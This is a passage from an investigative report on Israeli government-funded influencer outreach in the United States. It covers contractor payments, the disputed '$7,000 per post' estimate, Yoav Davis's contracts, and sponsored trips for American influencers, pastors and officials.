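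The second row of the table is a check on the higher figure. It divides the entire budget, with nothing set aside for lawyers, production or the owners, by the number of posts planned from July to November. The result is at most about $7,000 per post, which is close to the highest average the full programme could have paid if the group delivered the planned posts. The true average was probably well below that. Individual rates could still have varied widely, since someone with a million followers can charge much more than someone with 50,000.

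### Who received money

In an article from late 2025, The American Conservative examined the expenses in the September filing and identified several recipients. The Ron Paul Institute (2025), a libertarian group opposed to US intervention abroad, reposted an excerpt under the same title on 10 December. Haaretz had reported two more sums in November.

| Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose or role |
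|---|---|---|
| Nadav Shtrauchler, Israeli communications consultant | $15,000 | Consultant |
| Pnina Rezidor, Israeli digital marketer | $10,000 | Apparently "Project Services" |
| Matt Brown Group, Minnesota | $7,880 | Consulting |
| Mark Forrester | $2,000 | Consulting |
| Candor Marketing, South Carolina | $2,000 | "Pre-payment for future content generation" |
| Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman, law firm | Not reported | Legal counsel |

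The known sums total $36,880, less than a fifth of what Bridges Partners had received. None has a label such as "post" or "influencer fee".

Matt Brown, an evangelist and author with a million Facebook followers, is the closest to an influencer. The Matt Brown Group manages his content. Bridges Partners recorded the payment to his company as consulting, though the amount, about $7,000, could be read as the price of one post. Brown had spoken up for Israel in 2020 and 2024, before this contract, and had travelled there several times with a Christian group. The American Conservative could not establish what the fee was for, and suggested that he might help to find and manage influencers. He did not answer its email.

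Forrester appears to be the chief communications officer of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination. The magazine inferred this from his name and his links to Brown and Steinberg. He did not answer its email either. A fee of $2,000 is plausible for a few conversations about how to approach Pentecostal audiences.

The $2,000 prepayment to Candor Marketing is the only payment clearly connected with making content. An evangelical couple own the company, which produces social media material and runs advertisements for clients such as Christian fitness trainers and business coaches. It is not known whether the material would have been published under an influencer's name, on a company page or at all.

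Shtrauchler's role is also uncertain. He is a former major in the Israeli army's spokesperson unit, and Haaretz reported that he had worked with Netanyahu and with the families of Israeli hostages. His fee was the largest reported, about twice Brown's, so at least as much of the early spending went to Israeli professionals as to American Christians.

The American Conservative's headline therefore goes further than the article's evidence, because the two men it discusses most received consulting fees. The "Trump ties" are also mostly indirect. Brown wrote a column for a magazine owned by Salem Media, where Parscale became chief strategy officer in 2025. CityServe, the charity Steinberg works with, has run projects with Ivanka Trump. None of this suggests that the Trump family was involved in the Esther Project. The article is more convincing about the intended audience. Judging by Steinberg's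 contacts and these early payments, Bridges Partners was probably looking for evangelical influencers. The magazine drew the same conclusion but acknowledged that nobody had identified a paid one.

Later reporting has added little about this firm. The expenses in the September filing end in the middle of that month, before most of the money was due. The Quincy Institute's 2026 study still describes the programme by its planned budget and headcount, and reports that none of the influencers has registered as a foreign agent. Ynet's *$45 million for AI text messages* (July 2026) mentioned a payment to a company owned by the evangelical influencers Stefanie and Caleb Rouse, but did not say which contractor made it.

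It is also unclear whether any of the planned posts appeared. For an early October follow-up, *Who are the 'influencers' Israel is paying $7k per post?*, Responsible Statecraft searched X, TikTok and Instagram for the standard FARA notice with Bridges Partners' name and found nothing. The influencers could have posted without the notice, or there may have been few posts to find. In November, the magazine's *DOJ asked to reveal names of Israeli influencers in US* was written as though the group had been posting for five months, which was the contract's timetable. The complaint to the Justice Department reproduced in Public Citizen's *FARA Complaint Alleges U.S-Based Social Media Influencers Are Acting as Agents* likewise treats all 14 to 18 influencers as already being paid.

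### "$7,000" as an accusation

Other outlets soon repeated the estimate without its caveats. Middle East Eye wrote that each post could "potentially earn as much as $6,000", with some earning more than $7,000, treating the low and high estimates of an average as prices for different posts. IMEMC, a Palestinian news site, wrote that leaked documents "reveal" payments of up to $7,000 per post. The documents were public filings, and Responsible Statecraft had calculated the figure by division. Havas did not answer the magazine's questions about pay, and Bridges Partners did not reply to JTA, so neither corrected the figure while it was spreading.

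By late October the number had become a meme. According to Al Jazeera's *How is Israel using US PR firms to frame its Gaza war?* (2025), opponents of Israel regularly posted it under material they suspected was part of the campaign, to suggest that Israel had "bought" the person behind it. They had no list of names, so anyone who defended Israel online could become a target.

Early coverage made some people more likely targets than others. Netanyahu had met a group of pro-Israel influencers in New York days before the story broke. Responsible Statecraft opened its article with his remark there about "our influencers" and then turned to what "these influencers" were earning. JTA's report on the Esther Project also described the meeting and included a photograph of it. After attendees complained, JTA removed the photograph, edited the text and added a note that it had not meant to connect them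 with the project or its payments.

Lizzy Savetsky, a fashion and lifestyle influencer who now posts mostly in support of Israel, was at the meeting with Netanyahu. She denied receiving money from Israel, The Jerusalem Post reported on 30 October, and nothing in the accounts of Bridges Partners' filing contradicts her. Attending the meeting isn't evidence of a contract, and many of those who attended had supported Israel for years without one.

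Even so, outsiders can't easily check a denial like hers while Bridges Partners keeps its list private. The denial may also answer only part of what a follower wants to know, because someone who accepted a free trip can still truthfully say they took no money for a post. A conservative influencer told the Quincy Institute that Israel usually covers flights and hotels and does not pay people directly, so when they say that Israel isn't paying them, "technically they're not".

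All this probably made the programme less useful to Israel. An influencer's endorsement is worth paying for because followers take it as a personal opinion, and the meme gave them a reason to doubt even unpaid endorsements. Jack Cocchiarella, a left-leaning commentator with 1.5 million YouTube subscribers, told the institute that many influencers are "very susceptible" to this kind of outreach, but doubted that it would work on their audiences. He thought that people planning such campaigns put too much faith in a single viral TikTok post.

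### Genesis 21 Consulting and the pilots of 2026

Bridges Partners and Genesis 21 Consulting both had briefs to deal with influencers. Israel hired Genesis 21 in August 2025, when the Esther Project was supposed to be under way, for "content creation, and influencer outreach aimed at improving Israel's public image", along with general communications advice. The Quincy Institute's study quotes this description but names no influencer whom the firm contacted or paid. "Outreach" could mean anything from sending people video clips to negotiating fees. The description is more explicit than Steinberg's "cultural interchange" about the aim of improving Israel's image.

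No contract made public in 2026 is known to continue the Esther Project. Piro's pilot is the same size, but much of its budget is for video. Starboard runs a network of conservative news sites and has worked for Donald Trump's fundraising committee. In late October 2026, it registered to carry out a $500,000 campaign for Israel. Shaw (2026) reported the registration in *Israel Hires Trump Fundraising Vendor for 'Persuasion Pilot'*, published the day before the midterm elections.

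A smaller pilot is closer to what Bridges Partners was trying to do. *Israel-Backed Debaters to Film Americans for Viral Videos, FARA Shows* (Kurunç, 2026) describes a $250,000 plan to train Israeli debaters and send them to American campuses, where they would film unscripted arguments with people they meet and make viral videos from the footage. The debaters will mostly have to build their own audiences, whereas the Esther Project was meant to use those of established American influencers. Viewers will at least be able to see that the debaters are Israeli.

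## Payments to companies owned by named influencers

Nobody has identified the Esther Project's influencers, but The Wall Street Journal named three people whose companies had a contract with Israel or had received money from one of its contractors. Yoav Davis founded Jews of NY, an Instagram page with about 193,000 followers, and runs a marketing company that took on two jobs for Israel in early 2024. Stefanie and Caleb Rouse, who give Christian relationship advice online, own a company that received $4,500 in 2025. Davis's documents come close to describing paid posts but don't identify any, and the only public explanation for the payment to the Rouses' company is a three-word phrase.

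### Yoav Davis's two contracts

Jews of NY calls itself a publication "dedicated to Jewish inspiration in the big city", according to the Quincy Institute. Davis's company, Davis Media NY, is much older than the firms that Havas hired in the summer of 2025. Davis Media NY's *Exhibit C* (2025) contains New York State papers from December 2017, which he signed as chief executive. (He is not the Matt Davis who presents the Bible course for Show Faith by Works.)

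The company reported two agreements to work for the Foreign Ministry through intermediaries, one with Havas and the other with an Israeli company called L.D.R.S Group. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) received the exhibits on both agreements on the evening of 12 October 2025.

| | Through Havas Media Germany | Through L.D.R.S Group, Tel Aviv |
|---|---|---|
| Date of agreement | 16 January 2024 | 25 February 2024 |
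| Purpose, as Davis described it | "Hostage awareness campaign" | "Hostage and humanitarian awareness" |
| Services | Consulting and social media promotion | Managing up to 10 influencers |
| Period | 16–31 January 2024 | From 25 February 2024, with no fixed end |
| Pay | $8,000 | $10,000 a month, plus 15% of the cost of the influencers' contracts |
| Political activity, according to Davis | Yes | No |

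Israel was therefore paying for influencer work about three months after the Hamas attack of October 2023, well before Project 545 or the Esther Project existed. Davis named no Israeli official as his contact. In the space for one on the form, he wrote that he had worked through Havas and L.D.R.S.

#### The Havas order

The one-page order attached to the Havas exhibit lists LaPam as the client and "Swords of Iron", Israel's official name for the war in Gaza, as the campaign. Havas dated the order 29 February 2024, four weeks after the work had ended, so Davis probably did the job before getting the paperwork.

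The order lists the $8,000 as a fee under a German heading that means "influencer costs". A comment describes it as a "partial calculation" for consulting and "Social Media Promotion", which suggests that it was part of a larger sum. The order doesn't mention Jews of NY, a number of posts or a price per post.

#### The L.D.R.S contract

Under the second agreement, Davis was to manage other influencers, called "talents" in the contract. He would help negotiate with them, handle daily communication and make sure they delivered or shared five pieces of content a week, on time and to an agreed standard. He also had to assign one employee to the project. As with the Esther Project, it is unclear whether the quota applied to each influencer or to the whole group.

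The contract entitled Davis to a 15% commission on the cost of the influencers' contracts, on top of his monthly fee. L.D.R.S also agreed not to use anyone he had signed up unless it kept him on, which suggests that it valued his contacts at least as much as his own page. A confidentiality clause covers "information concerning talent". No filing shows that any influencer joined.

Davis also had to join weekly calls with the "Moovers influencer management team". Moovers is an online tool that encourages volunteers to promote pro-Israel posts and report hostile ones. *Online tool helps social media accounts amplify pro-Israel messages* (2024), by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research unit, cites a Washington Post report that Moovers was "directly tied to Israel". According to the Post, a marketing firm in Tel Aviv had promoted the tool as endorsed by LaPam. That firm could be L.D.R.S,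 but the contract doesn't specify the company's connection with Moovers. If Moovers users were also meant to spread the influencers' posts, five pieces a week could have reached far more people than the influencers' own followers.

Davis seems to have been hired both as an agent who manages influencers and as an influencer whom Israel paid to post, but news coverage has tended to describe only one of the two agreements. The Journal's account, as Ynet relayed it, mentions the calls with the management team and "contract talent management", which come from the L.D.R.S contract, and so gives the impression that he was an agent. The Quincy Institute describes the Havas work without mentioning L.D.R.S, which gives the impression that he was a paid influencer.

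### The $161,500 total

The Quincy Institute reports, without giving a breakdown, that Israel paid Davis $161,500 as part of the Swords of Iron campaign. This is by far the largest sum linked to a named influencer, but it appears in neither exhibit. The figure may come from Davis's short-form registrations, since those forms include questions about pay.

The known rates allow very different explanations for the $161,500. If Havas kept paying $8,000 every half-month, the total would cover about ten months of promotion and consulting. If L.D.R.S paid everything after the first $8,000, that would cover about 15 months of management fees, or fewer months plus commission. The total could also include money that Davis passed on to other influencers or spent on staff. Treating it as the price of posts on Jews of NY would therefore be a mistake.

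The institute also writes that Israel paid Davis $8,000 "between Jan. 16 and 31, 2024", but those are the dates of the work. The order is a booking dated a month later that requests an invoice from Davis, so he can't have been paid under it before March unless Havas had given him an advance.

### Twenty-one months before registration

Davis registered almost 21 months after the Havas agreement and more than 19 months after the one with L.D.R.S. According to a note on the registration form, an agent must register within ten days of becoming one and before starting work. If the Havas job required registration, the ten-day period ended on 26 January 2024, midway through the two weeks the order covers.

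Davis classed the Havas job as political activity, which made it harder to argue that the job had not required registration. Yet on the same form he said his company had done no registrable work for the client before registering. He also reported no income for a period that starts 60 days before the duty to register arose. If the duty arose in January 2024, both answers conflict with the order attached to the form. He may have thought the questions covered only the weeks before October 2025, or that an exemption had applied until then.

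It is also hard to see why he classed only one of the two jobs as political. Their stated purposes are almost identical, and the L.D.R.S contract, with up to ten influencers and a weekly quota, looks like the larger effort to sway the public.

He filed the forms 12 days after Responsible Statecraft published its story about $7,000 posts, and about two weeks after Bridges Partners and Show Faith by Works registered. The publicity may have prompted him, but he hasn't explained the timing. The company's known filings all date from that evening and don't include a supplemental statement.

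Followers who saw Jews of NY's posts in January 2024 could not look up the contract, because no public record of it existed until nearly two years later.

### What Jews of NY posted

The Quincy Institute reviewed the page's posts from 16 to 31 January 2024 and found several videos that called on Hamas to release the hostages or drew attention to the massacres of 7 October. These videos fit the "hostage awareness campaign" that Davis declared. However, an unpaid Jewish page in New York could have posted similar videos, because the hostages were a constant subject in Jewish communities that winter. Comparing the videos with posts from the weeks before and after the contract might show whether the page had changed its output, but the institute doesn't make that comparison.

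The institute singles out a video from 27 January in which the influencer Daniel Ryan Spaulding walks around the United Nations and blames a "radical Islamist Nazi death cult" for convincing the world that the victims of genocide are its perpetrators. That day was International Holocaust Remembrance Day, and the caption was about gay men as victims of the Nazis. A day earlier, the International Court of Justice had ordered Israel to take steps to prevent genocide in Gaza. Both events gave Spaulding obvious reasons to make the video that week, and it fits a hostage campaign less well than the other posts do. No document shows that he received money or that the video was part of Davis's work for Havas.

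The link is even weaker for a video Ynet describes from the Jerusalem Pride parade in June 2026, in which Davis calls Israel "undoubtedly the safest place in the Middle East" for LGBTQ people. He recorded it more than two years after the two weeks covered by the only public order, and it has nothing to do with hostages. The L.D.R.S contract had no end date and could in theory still have been in force, but it was for managing other people's posts. Davis doesn't disclose whether Israel has paid for his posts or travel, and he did not respond to the Journal's requests for comment.

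Davis regularly defends Israel and appears sincere, so his opinions are not evidence that he was paid. His record and apparent sincerity would also make an advertiser want to hire someone like him.

### Stefanie and Caleb Rouse

The Rouses are a married couple who focus on relationships. In an interview with the online magazine CanvasRebel, they describe their work as a faith-based coaching practice for Christians who are single, dating or married. A Bible.com profile, *Stefanie Rouse*, describes her as a digital creator, author and relationship counsellor with a master's degree in marriage and family therapy. The couple also wrote *Wholehearted Love*, a book they discussed in *Healing Through Grief, Removing Masks, Finding Wholehearted Love*, an episode of Marriage After God's Christian marriage podcast.

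Ynet's one example of the Rouses' posts is a list of "10 things to pray over your marriage", and it cites nothing they published about Israel before or after the payment. The Rouses did not respond to requests for comment. The $4,500 could have paid for posts that nobody has identified, for marketing advice, or for promoting an event or product to their audience.

An evangelical couple would have been a sensible choice for Israel's contractors even with no record of political commentary. The government feared losing support among younger evangelicals, and followers who come for advice on prayer and marriage may never watch a video by a professional advocate for Israel.

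#### Who paid them

The contractor that made the payment remains unidentified, though the wording of the entry resembles the spending lists that registered agents file.

Show Faith by Works is an obvious candidate because it worked with evangelicals and had planned to hire influencers. However, between late September and mid-December 2025, its filed list of payments has no entry for the Rouses and none labelled "strategic marketing promotion". Two listed payments of exactly $4,500 went to its own staff.

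Bridges Partners seems more likely to have paid the Rouses, since it had already paid several evangelicals and marketers similar sums. They are not among its known early recipients, but the available accounts stop in mid-September. If Bridges Partners did pay them, they would be the first influencers publicly linked to the Esther Project by name, so it would be unfair to link them to it without seeing the payment in the firm's accounts. Genesis 21 Consulting is another possible payer.

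The amount doesn't show what the money was for either, since $4,500 would have bought about a dozen posts at the lowest estimated price but less than one at Responsible Statecraft's estimate for the Esther Project.

### From a company's account to a post

According to Ynet's summary of the Journal's findings, Israel and its registered agents paid influencers' companies, but the documents "do not specify payment for posts". A company can also earn money from work that never appears on its owner's page, such as advising on strategy, producing videos for someone else to publish, buying advertising or recruiting other influencers, as Davis's company did.

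HonestReporting's *Are Pro-Israel Influencers Really Being Paid $7,000 Per Post* makes a similar objection to the estimate for the Esther Project, and adds that the budget phases in the filing were marked "No Contract". HonestReporting is a pro-Israel media watchdog and was among the groups the Foreign Ministry consulted when designing Project 545, but it is right that a budget can't show who received money.

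The objection is weaker in Davis's case. His order names the supplier, the fee and the dates, and it describes part of the work as promotion on social media. Since he ran a popular page and Havas booked the fee as an influencer cost, at least some of the $8,000 probably paid for activity on his own accounts. The Quincy Institute goes a little further and assumes that some posts were sponsored, writing that the contract doesn't give "a breakdown of which posts are sponsored". For the Rouses, the recipient is named and the sum is known, but there is too little information about the work to make even a cautious guess.

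The best evidence of an arrangement to pay for posts is in the L.D.R.S contract, which is more explicit than anything known about Davis's own page. It provides for paid influencers who must deliver or share a fixed number of pieces every week. These influencers are people other than Davis, and their names are confidential.

Even a complete list of sponsored posts would miss some of the money's effect. Someone who earns a monthly fee from a government's contractor has a reason to avoid criticising that government, including in posts that nobody ordered. A fee can also go to someone who would have posted the same things for nothing. Payment records can't distinguish these cases, though they could at least show which posts the client had bought. In the standard terms printed on Davis's order, Havas asks suppliers to include placement and performance figures with their invoices. If Davis did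 so, Havas should have a record of what it got for its $8,000.

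## Free trips and meetings for American influencers

Many more American influencers have accepted a trip to Israel than are known to have taken a fee. On a typical trip, the organiser pays for hotels, meals, transport and often flights, and arranges meetings with ministers and soldiers that a tourist couldn't get. The organiser hopes the guests will post about what they see. Because the government pays the organiser, guests can truthfully say that Israel didn't pay them.

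The Quincy Institute reports that the Foreign Ministry sponsored 300 delegations in 2025, with 6,000 participants from 70 countries, and that it sponsors more groups from the United States than from any other country. If the ministry spent all of the roughly $40 million set aside for delegations that year on those participants, the average was about $6,700 each.

Israeli officials were considering such trips well before Project 545. In November 2023 Voices of Israel, a state-funded company under the Diaspora Affairs Ministry, offered to pay half the cost of projects that would improve the country's standing if a private donor paid the rest. *Documents expose Israel's state-funded propaganda network* (Bartal and Al Magrebi, 2026) reports that proposals began arriving within a day, including some for influencer tours. It draws on files that were publicly accessible because of a flaw in the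 company's website. The files show interest in the funding, but most don't show whether the company approved a proposal, so they are weaker evidence that the trips took place.

Private donors pay for similar visits, so an influencer's favorable video from Israel is not evidence that the Israeli government paid for the trip. JNS's *If Israel can't bring it to social media, bring the social media* describes Yalla Israel, which has brought about 100 influencers to the country on "VIP experiences" with fine dining and access to archaeological sites. It looks for people with an average of 3 million followers and gets its money from the Adelson Family Foundation and the Maccabee Task Force Foundation.

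### The Israel365 trip of August 2025

The best-documented government-funded trip took 15 young supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement to Israel in August 2025. Israel365 Action, part of an Orthodox Jewish group that promotes ties with Christians, organised it. Its director, Rabbi Pesach Wolicki, thought MAGA had no "authentic voices" in Israel explaining the war to it. In Jewish Insider's *A trip to Israel becomes a wake-up call for MAGA influencers* (2025), he traces the trip to America Fest, a conservative youth event in December 2024, where he met people who manage and promote conservative influencers. They agreed to recruit the travellers, while Israel365 would run the trip and find the funding.

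Wolicki declined to name the recruiters. Their business may be B&B Digital Media, which is listed as joint organiser on the registration page, Israel365's *America First Influencer Trip to Israel*. The page gives a registration deadline of 22 May 2025. The ministry document that called MAGA support "vital for Israel" dates from June, so officials seem to have funded a trip that was already being organised. They wrote in the same document that older Republicans remained supportive but that positive views of Israel were "declining in every age group".

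Published figures for the contract differ. Haaretz put it at 290,000 shekels (about $86,000), according to L'Orient Today's *Israel bets on MAGA influencers to win over US youth*. The Quincy Institute gives $93,000, which is about 290,000 shekels at the exchange rate it uses for the 2026 budget. Axios' *Israel courts MAGA influencers amid Gaza backlash* (2025) gives $70,000, citing a ministry memo. Exchange rates can't explain a gap that large. Depending on the figure, the ministry paid about $4,700 to $6,200 per traveller. The full cost per person was probably higher, because the ministry was not the only funder.

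The contract was for 16 influencers under 30 with "up to hundreds of thousands to millions of followers". At least two of those who went had much smaller audiences. Jayne Zirkle had almost 52,000 followers on X, and Fabian Garcia had about 27,000 on Instagram and 36,000 on TikTok. Jewish Insider also names Cam Higby, Lance Johnston, Avery Daye and Xaviaer DuRousseau, but neither it nor Axios identifies the other nine.

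According to a memo to the travellers, Israel365 covered hotels, transport, meals, activities and armed guards, and asked for passport details to book their flights. The group visited the Western Wall, the West Bank, the places Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, and the Golan Heights, where they heard about violence against the Druze minority across the Syrian border. They met US ambassador Mike Huckabee, Israeli diaspora minister Amichai Chikli, and Khaled Abu Toameh, a journalist who had covered Palestinian affairs for The Jerusalem Post. The trip ended at the base of Yahalom, an army engineering unit, where they had a barbecue with soldiers who had fought in Gaza.

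Wolicki said he had tried to add "first person stories from real people" at every stop and had encouraged them to spend the whole day with the group. This made sense for guests who tell stories for a living, but it also meant he chose whose stories they heard. Neither account of the itinerary mentions an Israeli or Palestinian opponent of the war. Casey Michel, who wrote a book on foreign lobbying, told the Quincy Institute that governments like such trips because they largely control what visitors see and hear for days or weeks.

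#### Lance Johnston's change of mind

Johnston, who posts as LanceVideos, is the clearest case of a participant who says the trip changed his views. He told Jewish Insider that he "used to be pretty anti-Israel", meaning he didn't want to send it a lot of money to fight wars. People in America had also told him that Israeli soldiers might hurt him for being a Christian. At the barbecue he wore crosses and had a Christian tattoo showing, and the soldiers didn't mention either. He said they were "just kind of like homies". He now accepted sending Israel weapons, but not American troops.

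Johnston was a useful convert because US arms matter a great deal to Israel, but he had been easy to recruit for the trip. Higby, a close friend, put him in touch with the organisers, and he agreed to go after asking at a dinner whether the women in Israel were attractive. He gave the interview in the same month as the trip, too soon to show whether his change of view would last. His reasons had more to do with the soldiers' friendliness than with how the army was fighting in Gaza.

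Wolicki, who had organised the trip and had good reason to remember it as a success, said that several others had told him that what they had heard about Israel was a lie.

### James Maslow and other sponsored groups

The Quincy Institute found payments for several other groups in Israeli procurement records. The table gives the institute's figures.

| Group or organiser | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
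| "Delegation of American influencer James Maslow" | Trip date not given | More than $52,000 |
| Orthodox Jewish Chamber of Commerce, for conservative media figures and influencers | Contract, June 2025 | $120,000 |
| Influencers from Chicago | July 2025 | $77,000 |
| Influencers from New York | October 2025 | $75,000 |
| Eagles' Wings, including Christian influencer delegations | Contract, September 2025 | Part of $700,000 |

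Maslow is the closest to a celebrity of anyone in these records. He is an actor and musician who was in Big Time Rush, the band from the Nickelodeon series of the same name, and he has more than 2 million Instagram followers. The word "delegation" suggests that the $52,000 paid for a group's travel and was not his fee. At about $6,000 per person, it would have covered eight or nine people, but the institute doesn't say who else went.

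After the trip, Maslow wrote on Instagram in defence of Israel's June 2025 war with Iran: "Israel isn't starting a war — it's stopping one." The institute calls him an outspoken defender of Israel, and he might well have written this without the trip. For the ministry, a friendly guest like Maslow is safer than a sceptic like Johnston, though he can change fewer minds because his followers already know his views.

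If they cost about the same per person, the Chicago and New York groups would have had about a dozen members each. The institute does not name any of the members. The ministry awarded the chamber of commerce its contract without a tender because, it said, the participants were "prominent opinion leaders and influencers in the conservative media".

The influencer trips within the Eagles' Wings grant have no separate published price. The ministry earmarked $245,000 of the $700,000 for a week of lobbying on Capitol Hill, which leaves at most $455,000 for the trips, music festivals and other events together. Officials wanted the project to stop churchgoers and priests "from adopting pro–BDS and anti–Israeli positions". BDS is the Palestinian-led movement to boycott Israel.

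In the largest of these visits, 1,000 evangelical pastors flew to Israel in December 2025 on a fully funded trip backed by the ministry. They received military briefings, met officials and were told not to evangelise. The organiser, Mike Evans, said they produced 30,000 social media posts, which were seen by more than 20 million people. That works out to 30 posts per pastor and fewer than 700 viewers per post.

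### Trips in 2026

In November 2026 the Foreign Ministry brought 250 young leaders, influencers and elected officials from across the United States to Israel for a week. The trip was part of the "50 States, One Israel" programme, which had hosted 250 state legislators in September 2025 and 250 people from the technology industry in October 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Foreign Minister Sa'ar welcomes delegation of 250 US leaders to Israel* lists state legislators, opinion leaders, and student and religious leaders among the November guests. Neither that article nor Ynet's Hebrew report gives the number of influencers.

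Lior Haiat, the ministry's head of North American affairs, explained the reason for the programme in Eichner's Ynet report *Tomorrow's Washington is in Florida and Montana* (2026). He said the people who will decide the level of American support in five to ten years now live in places like Florida, Montana and Hawaii, and Israel has to reach them before they get to Washington. According to the ministry, 70% of sitting members of Congress came from state legislatures, and 90% of the roughly 100 new members had never spoken publicly about Israel.

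Eichner puts the cost at about 5 million shekels. If that covers only the November group, it is 20,000 shekels a person, slightly more than the 18,125 shekels per influencer in the Israel365 contract. His wording could also mean that the sum covers all three groups, but about 6,700 shekels a person would be very little for a week in Israel with flights from Montana or Hawaii.

The most talked-about influencer visit of 2026 has no known government sponsor. Braden Peters, a 20-year-old known online as Clavicular, makes videos about improving men's looks. He arrived in Israel in July, about six months after appearing in a video singing along to Ye's song "Heil Hitler". He told The Free Press he came because a trip there was bound to go viral, as Goldberg (2026) reports in *Influencer's Israel trip ignited the Jewish World, but he claims it's apolitical*. He refused to make political statements,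 writing that it was "wildly irresponsible" to push someone his age to share political opinions with such a large audience.

During one livestream, a woman showing Peters around Tel Aviv said she ran the Israeli army's international TikTok account. The army said the soldier had acted without telling her commanders and would face discipline. Some pro-Israel influencers filmed with Peters to reach his audience, and others condemned them for it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Zionist influencers split over controversial influencer Clavicular's Israel trip*. His videos from beaches and nightclubs showed the side of Israel that the ministry's guests often post about. He remarked that TikTok had led him to expect bombs, then said, "It's a good time."

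### Content creators at a Gaza aid site

In the summer of 2025, the Israeli army and other government bodies, including the Diaspora Affairs Ministry, took some content creators into Gaza to see aid waiting there, according to *Israel’s Influencer Insiders* (2025), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review. Aid groups were accusing Israel at the time of severely restricting food deliveries to the territory, and Israel was barring the international press from it except for occasional visits under army escort.

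In July, an army spokesperson emailed Eitan Fischberger, an American-Israeli commentator and former air force technician with more than 53,000 followers on X, to ask if he wanted to go to Gaza. A few days later he drove to the Kerem Shalom crossing, where officers gave him a helmet and a flak jacket and took him a few minutes' drive inside, to a concrete lot full of flour, rice, cooking oil and tomato paste. Other creators were already filming there with selfie sticks. The government had also invited Noa Cochva, a former Miss Israel who lives in New York; Jeremy Awakens, a spirituality influencer; and DuRousseau, who went on the Israel365 trip.

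The army's chief spokesman, Brigadier General Effie Defrin, blamed the United Nations for failing to distribute the food. He also told the visitors that the army had to clear anything they posted, in case it could endanger military operations. Fischberger didn't mind this condition. He climbed onto the pallets, filmed what he said were 600 truckloads of supplies and captioned the video "View from the top of Mt. Aid in Gaza". The other creators also said in their videos that Israel was letting the aid in and the UN was not delivering it.

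The footage is good evidence that a lot of food was sitting at the crossing, but not of why it was still there or how much was reaching people elsewhere in Gaza. The UN had found that Israeli forces had killed more than a thousand Gazans trying to collect aid, and a camera at the depot would not have captured those killings.

The Diaspora Affairs Ministry claimed that posts from its trips had more than 15 million views within a few days. Fischberger also wrote an opinion article in The Wall Street Journal that blamed aid organisations for letting food rot. He said he had been with the army but did not mention that it had invited him as part of a visit for content creators.

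Fischberger said that neither Israel nor Bridges Partners, the firm behind the Esther Project, had paid him to go, and joked that he had lost money on petrol. Unlike guests on a free holiday, he lives in Israel and needed no flight or hotel. His benefit was the access, which gave him exclusive footage and helped him get into a major newspaper.

### Netanyahu's meetings

On 26 September 2025 Netanyahu met 20 pro-Israel American influencers at the Israeli consulate in New York, according to a photo caption in The Freelance's *Can you get $7000 per propaganda post?* He asked for help fighting back online, and the Quincy Institute quotes him urging his listeners to talk to other influencers too, calling them "very important". CJR quotes him telling influencers that "weapons change over time" and that the most important ones were now on social media, especially TikTok and X. He does not request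 a particular post or offer money in any of these remarks.

He used similar language with more traditional media. In August 2025, the Orthodox Jewish Chamber of Commerce held a gala for American journalists, including the head of the conservative news channel Newsmax, and he told them, "Now we have an army." This may have flattered people who already saw themselves as Israel's defenders, but it was awkward for anyone who wanted to be seen as independent.

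In July 2025, Netanyahu also appeared on the podcast of the NELK Boys, pro-Trump YouTubers popular with young men. Axios reported that their followers heavily criticised them for hosting him.

### Independence and cost

The Israel365 travellers who spoke to Axios presented the trip as research. Garcia said that seeing a place for yourself was "the only real way to give an unbiased opinion". Visiting does give people knowledge they can't get from a phone. However, these travellers did not choose where they went, and a visit works best as a check on propaganda when visitors choose for themselves.

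An influencer who had been on an earlier trip, speaking anonymously to the Quincy Institute, was less sure of its effects. The influencer described meeting families whose relatives Hamas had killed and said, "It kind of radicalizes you." The influencer recalled wanting to "take them all out" and called this a human reaction but not a good one. The influencer also wondered whether the hosts had "some evil meaning behind it" and said, "Maybe, I don't know."

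The same person lost 15,000 Instagram followers after posting about the trip. The institute doesn't give the size of the account, so it is hard to tell how significant the loss was, and nobody can check the number without knowing who the person was. But the loss fits the backlash other travellers faced. Wolicki said the Israel365 group talked throughout their trip about attacks from their own audiences. Commenters on Peters's livestreams told him to "kiss the wall", a far-right taunt that refers to the Western Wall, even though he had no known sponsor.

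Zirkle lost her job at Steve Bannon's "WarRoom" podcast, where she had worked for three and a half years, running its social media and sometimes hosting. Wolicki told Jewish Insider that Bannon fired her for going, and a source gave Axios the same reason. Bannon's spokesperson did not comment. Zirkle said only that she had chosen to go and was proud of it, and told Axios that she had received "a tremendous show of support".

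According to Wolicki, Bannon objected to the Foreign Ministry's funding. The backlash against the group also began before the trip, when Israeli media reported the contract, so their followers can't have been reacting only to what they posted. For influencers whose appeal rests on putting America first, a foreign government's sponsorship may do more harm than anything in their videos. This is also a problem for the ministry, because the influencers it most wants risk the most by accepting.

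### Refusals

Well-documented refusals are hard to find. The best-known dates from October 2023, before the current campaign, and involved an offer of money, not a trip. A TikTok creator named Christensen, who had close to 3 million followers, posted a screenshot of an email that offered him $5,000 to "pledge" his support for Israel. He called it "absolutely disgusting" and repeated his support for the Palestinians. Middle East Eye covered the offer in *TikTok influencer says he was offered money to support Israel* but could not verify the email. It also reported that other influencers had described approaches from pro-Israel groups.

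A widely shared post on X attributed the offer to "Israel", but nothing in Middle East Eye's account links it to the government. The email also told Christensen that he had fallen for the lies of "rabid dogs", an odd thing to write to a potential partner. The sender seems at least as likely to have been a private supporter of Israel or a prankster as a professional agency.

Other invitees may have refused less publicly. The Israel365 contract provided for 16 influencers and 15 travelled, but the sixteenth may have had other reasons for not going, or the organisers may never have filled the place. According to the Quincy Institute, a Texas megachurch pastor invited on the December 2025 trip looked at the itinerary and said that it felt "like an indoctrination trip, not ministry". The institute doesn't say whether the pastor went.

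## Brad Parscale and the posts against the Iran ceasefire

The most serious allegation about paid influencers concerns Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016 and managed most of his 2020 campaign. His company, Clock Tower X, has the largest known Israeli publicity contract in the United States. In July 2026 Time magazine reported that conservative influencers in a network linked to Parscale received money and suggested wording for their posts, and that a Trump administration official suspected him of organising attacks on the president's deal with Iran. Vice President JD Vance then accused people in the Israeli government of funding those attacks. Parscale denies the allegation, and no published document links any of the posts to him or to Israel.

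### How the contract grew

Parscale flew to Israel in late 2024 to pitch his services. According to Ynet's account of the Wall Street Journal investigation, he told officials that companies he had built or invested in were "probably the biggest thing outside Fox News" in the fight against misinformation and hatred of Jews. Israel hired Clock Tower X through Havas in September 2025 for $6 million, at $1.5 million a month.

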